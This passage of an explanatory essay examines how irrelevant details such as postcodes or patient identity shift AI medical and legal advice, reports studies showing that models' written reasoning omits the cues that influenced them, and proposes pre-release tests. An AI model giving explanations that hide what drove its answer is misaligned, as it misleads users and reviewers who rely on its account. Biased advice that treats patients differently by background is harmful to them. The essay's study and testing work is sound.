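The model has to answer from the form without seeing the patient's own account. In the study by Singh and colleagues, the gap was 4.9 points when models saw only the form and 6.5 when they also saw the account. However, they were more accurate overall when they saw the account, because the form had left out some facts, so a system that hides the original message needs a very complete form.

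A stable estimate doesn't guarantee stable advice either. Wong found that Gemini rated the headache at about 8 out of 10 for severity whatever the patient said about insurance, job or housing. Yet it recommended the emergency department in 23% of answers for a patient in one of the city's "nicer postcodes" and 73% for one in public housing. The symptoms were urgent for everyone, so the difficulty poorer patients may have getting an appointment elsewhere can't justify sending so few of the richer patients. If the answer had to identify the circumstance that changed the recommendation, a patient could correct a false assumption.

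The same separation would suit legal questions, such as whether a landlord's notice is valid. Singh and colleagues tested their remedies only on medical exam cases, so their figures may not apply to law.

### Whether visible reasoning reveals a cue's influence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not reveal whether an irrelevant cue affected the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose A more often for a new question and gave reasons that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found similar omissions in models trained to reason at length.

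Later studies found that models' explanations also leave out the influence of personal details. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that, on loan applications, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had as many biases missing from its explanations as the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) examined more than 21,000 reasons that models gave for choosing a physician. The physician's gender and ethnicity both affected the choice, but each appeared in at most 0.03% of the reasons.

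The cue in that study described the doctor, but models can also fail to mention cues about the user. Wong collected 2,100 Gemini answers to prompts that included a postcode, and none mentioned the postcode, income or access to care. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o and a medical Llama model on drug safety. Accuracy still differed between users after the researchers removed every case in which a model gave the user's identity as its reason.

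A model's explanation sometimes shows that an irrelevant detail affected its advice, as when GPT-4o cited patients' backgrounds to justify unnecessary mental health assessments. A reviewer can therefore treat a mention of such a detail as a warning. The lack of a mention is only weak evidence that the detail had no effect, because a postcode can shift the probabilities of the words in an answer without appearing in the reasoning. The reliable check is to change the detail and see whether the advice changes.

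### Testing before release

A sound test would include details that should change the advice as well as details that should not. For the patient with calf pain and a 6% chance of a clot, the versions might look like this:

| Change to the message | Correct result |
|---|---|
| None, run repeatedly | Shows the baseline variation |
| A harmless rewording of similar length | Same probability and advice |
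| Typing errors, an anxious tone or another name | Same probability and advice |
| Knee surgery two weeks ago | Higher probability, visit recommended |
| Four hours from the nearest hospital | Same probability, visit recommended |
| Location of the pain left out | A follow-up question |

Clinicians or lawyers should agree on the correct answers to the test cases in advance. The cases should include a representative sample as well as borderline ones, and cover both people who need help and people who don't. Each irrelevant detail should appear in several forms, such as a name and a dialect, because these can have opposite effects.

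*SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (2026) uses two measures that help to detect levelling down. Counterfactual consistency is the share of cases in which all versions get the same answer, and correct consistency is the share in which they all get the right answer. Developers should also report missed care and unnecessary care for each group, because a smaller gap between groups can hide worse results for everyone.

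A test for the effect of irrelevant details should itself be checked. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and then asked two Llama models whether the patient was male. One model's answer changed in 87% of cases and the other's in 96%, which showed that the method could detect a strong effect. They also raised the patient's age by one year, which should not affect the answer, and found almost no effect. If a developer can read the model's probabilities, comparing them reveals small shifts far better than counting changed answers.

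Finally, the test should cover the product people will use, including its hidden instructions, follow-up questions and free-text replies. The developer should repeat it after changing the model or the instructions. In Wong's experiment, the same instruction eliminated the effect of stated circumstances in Claude but left a 17-point difference in Gemini.
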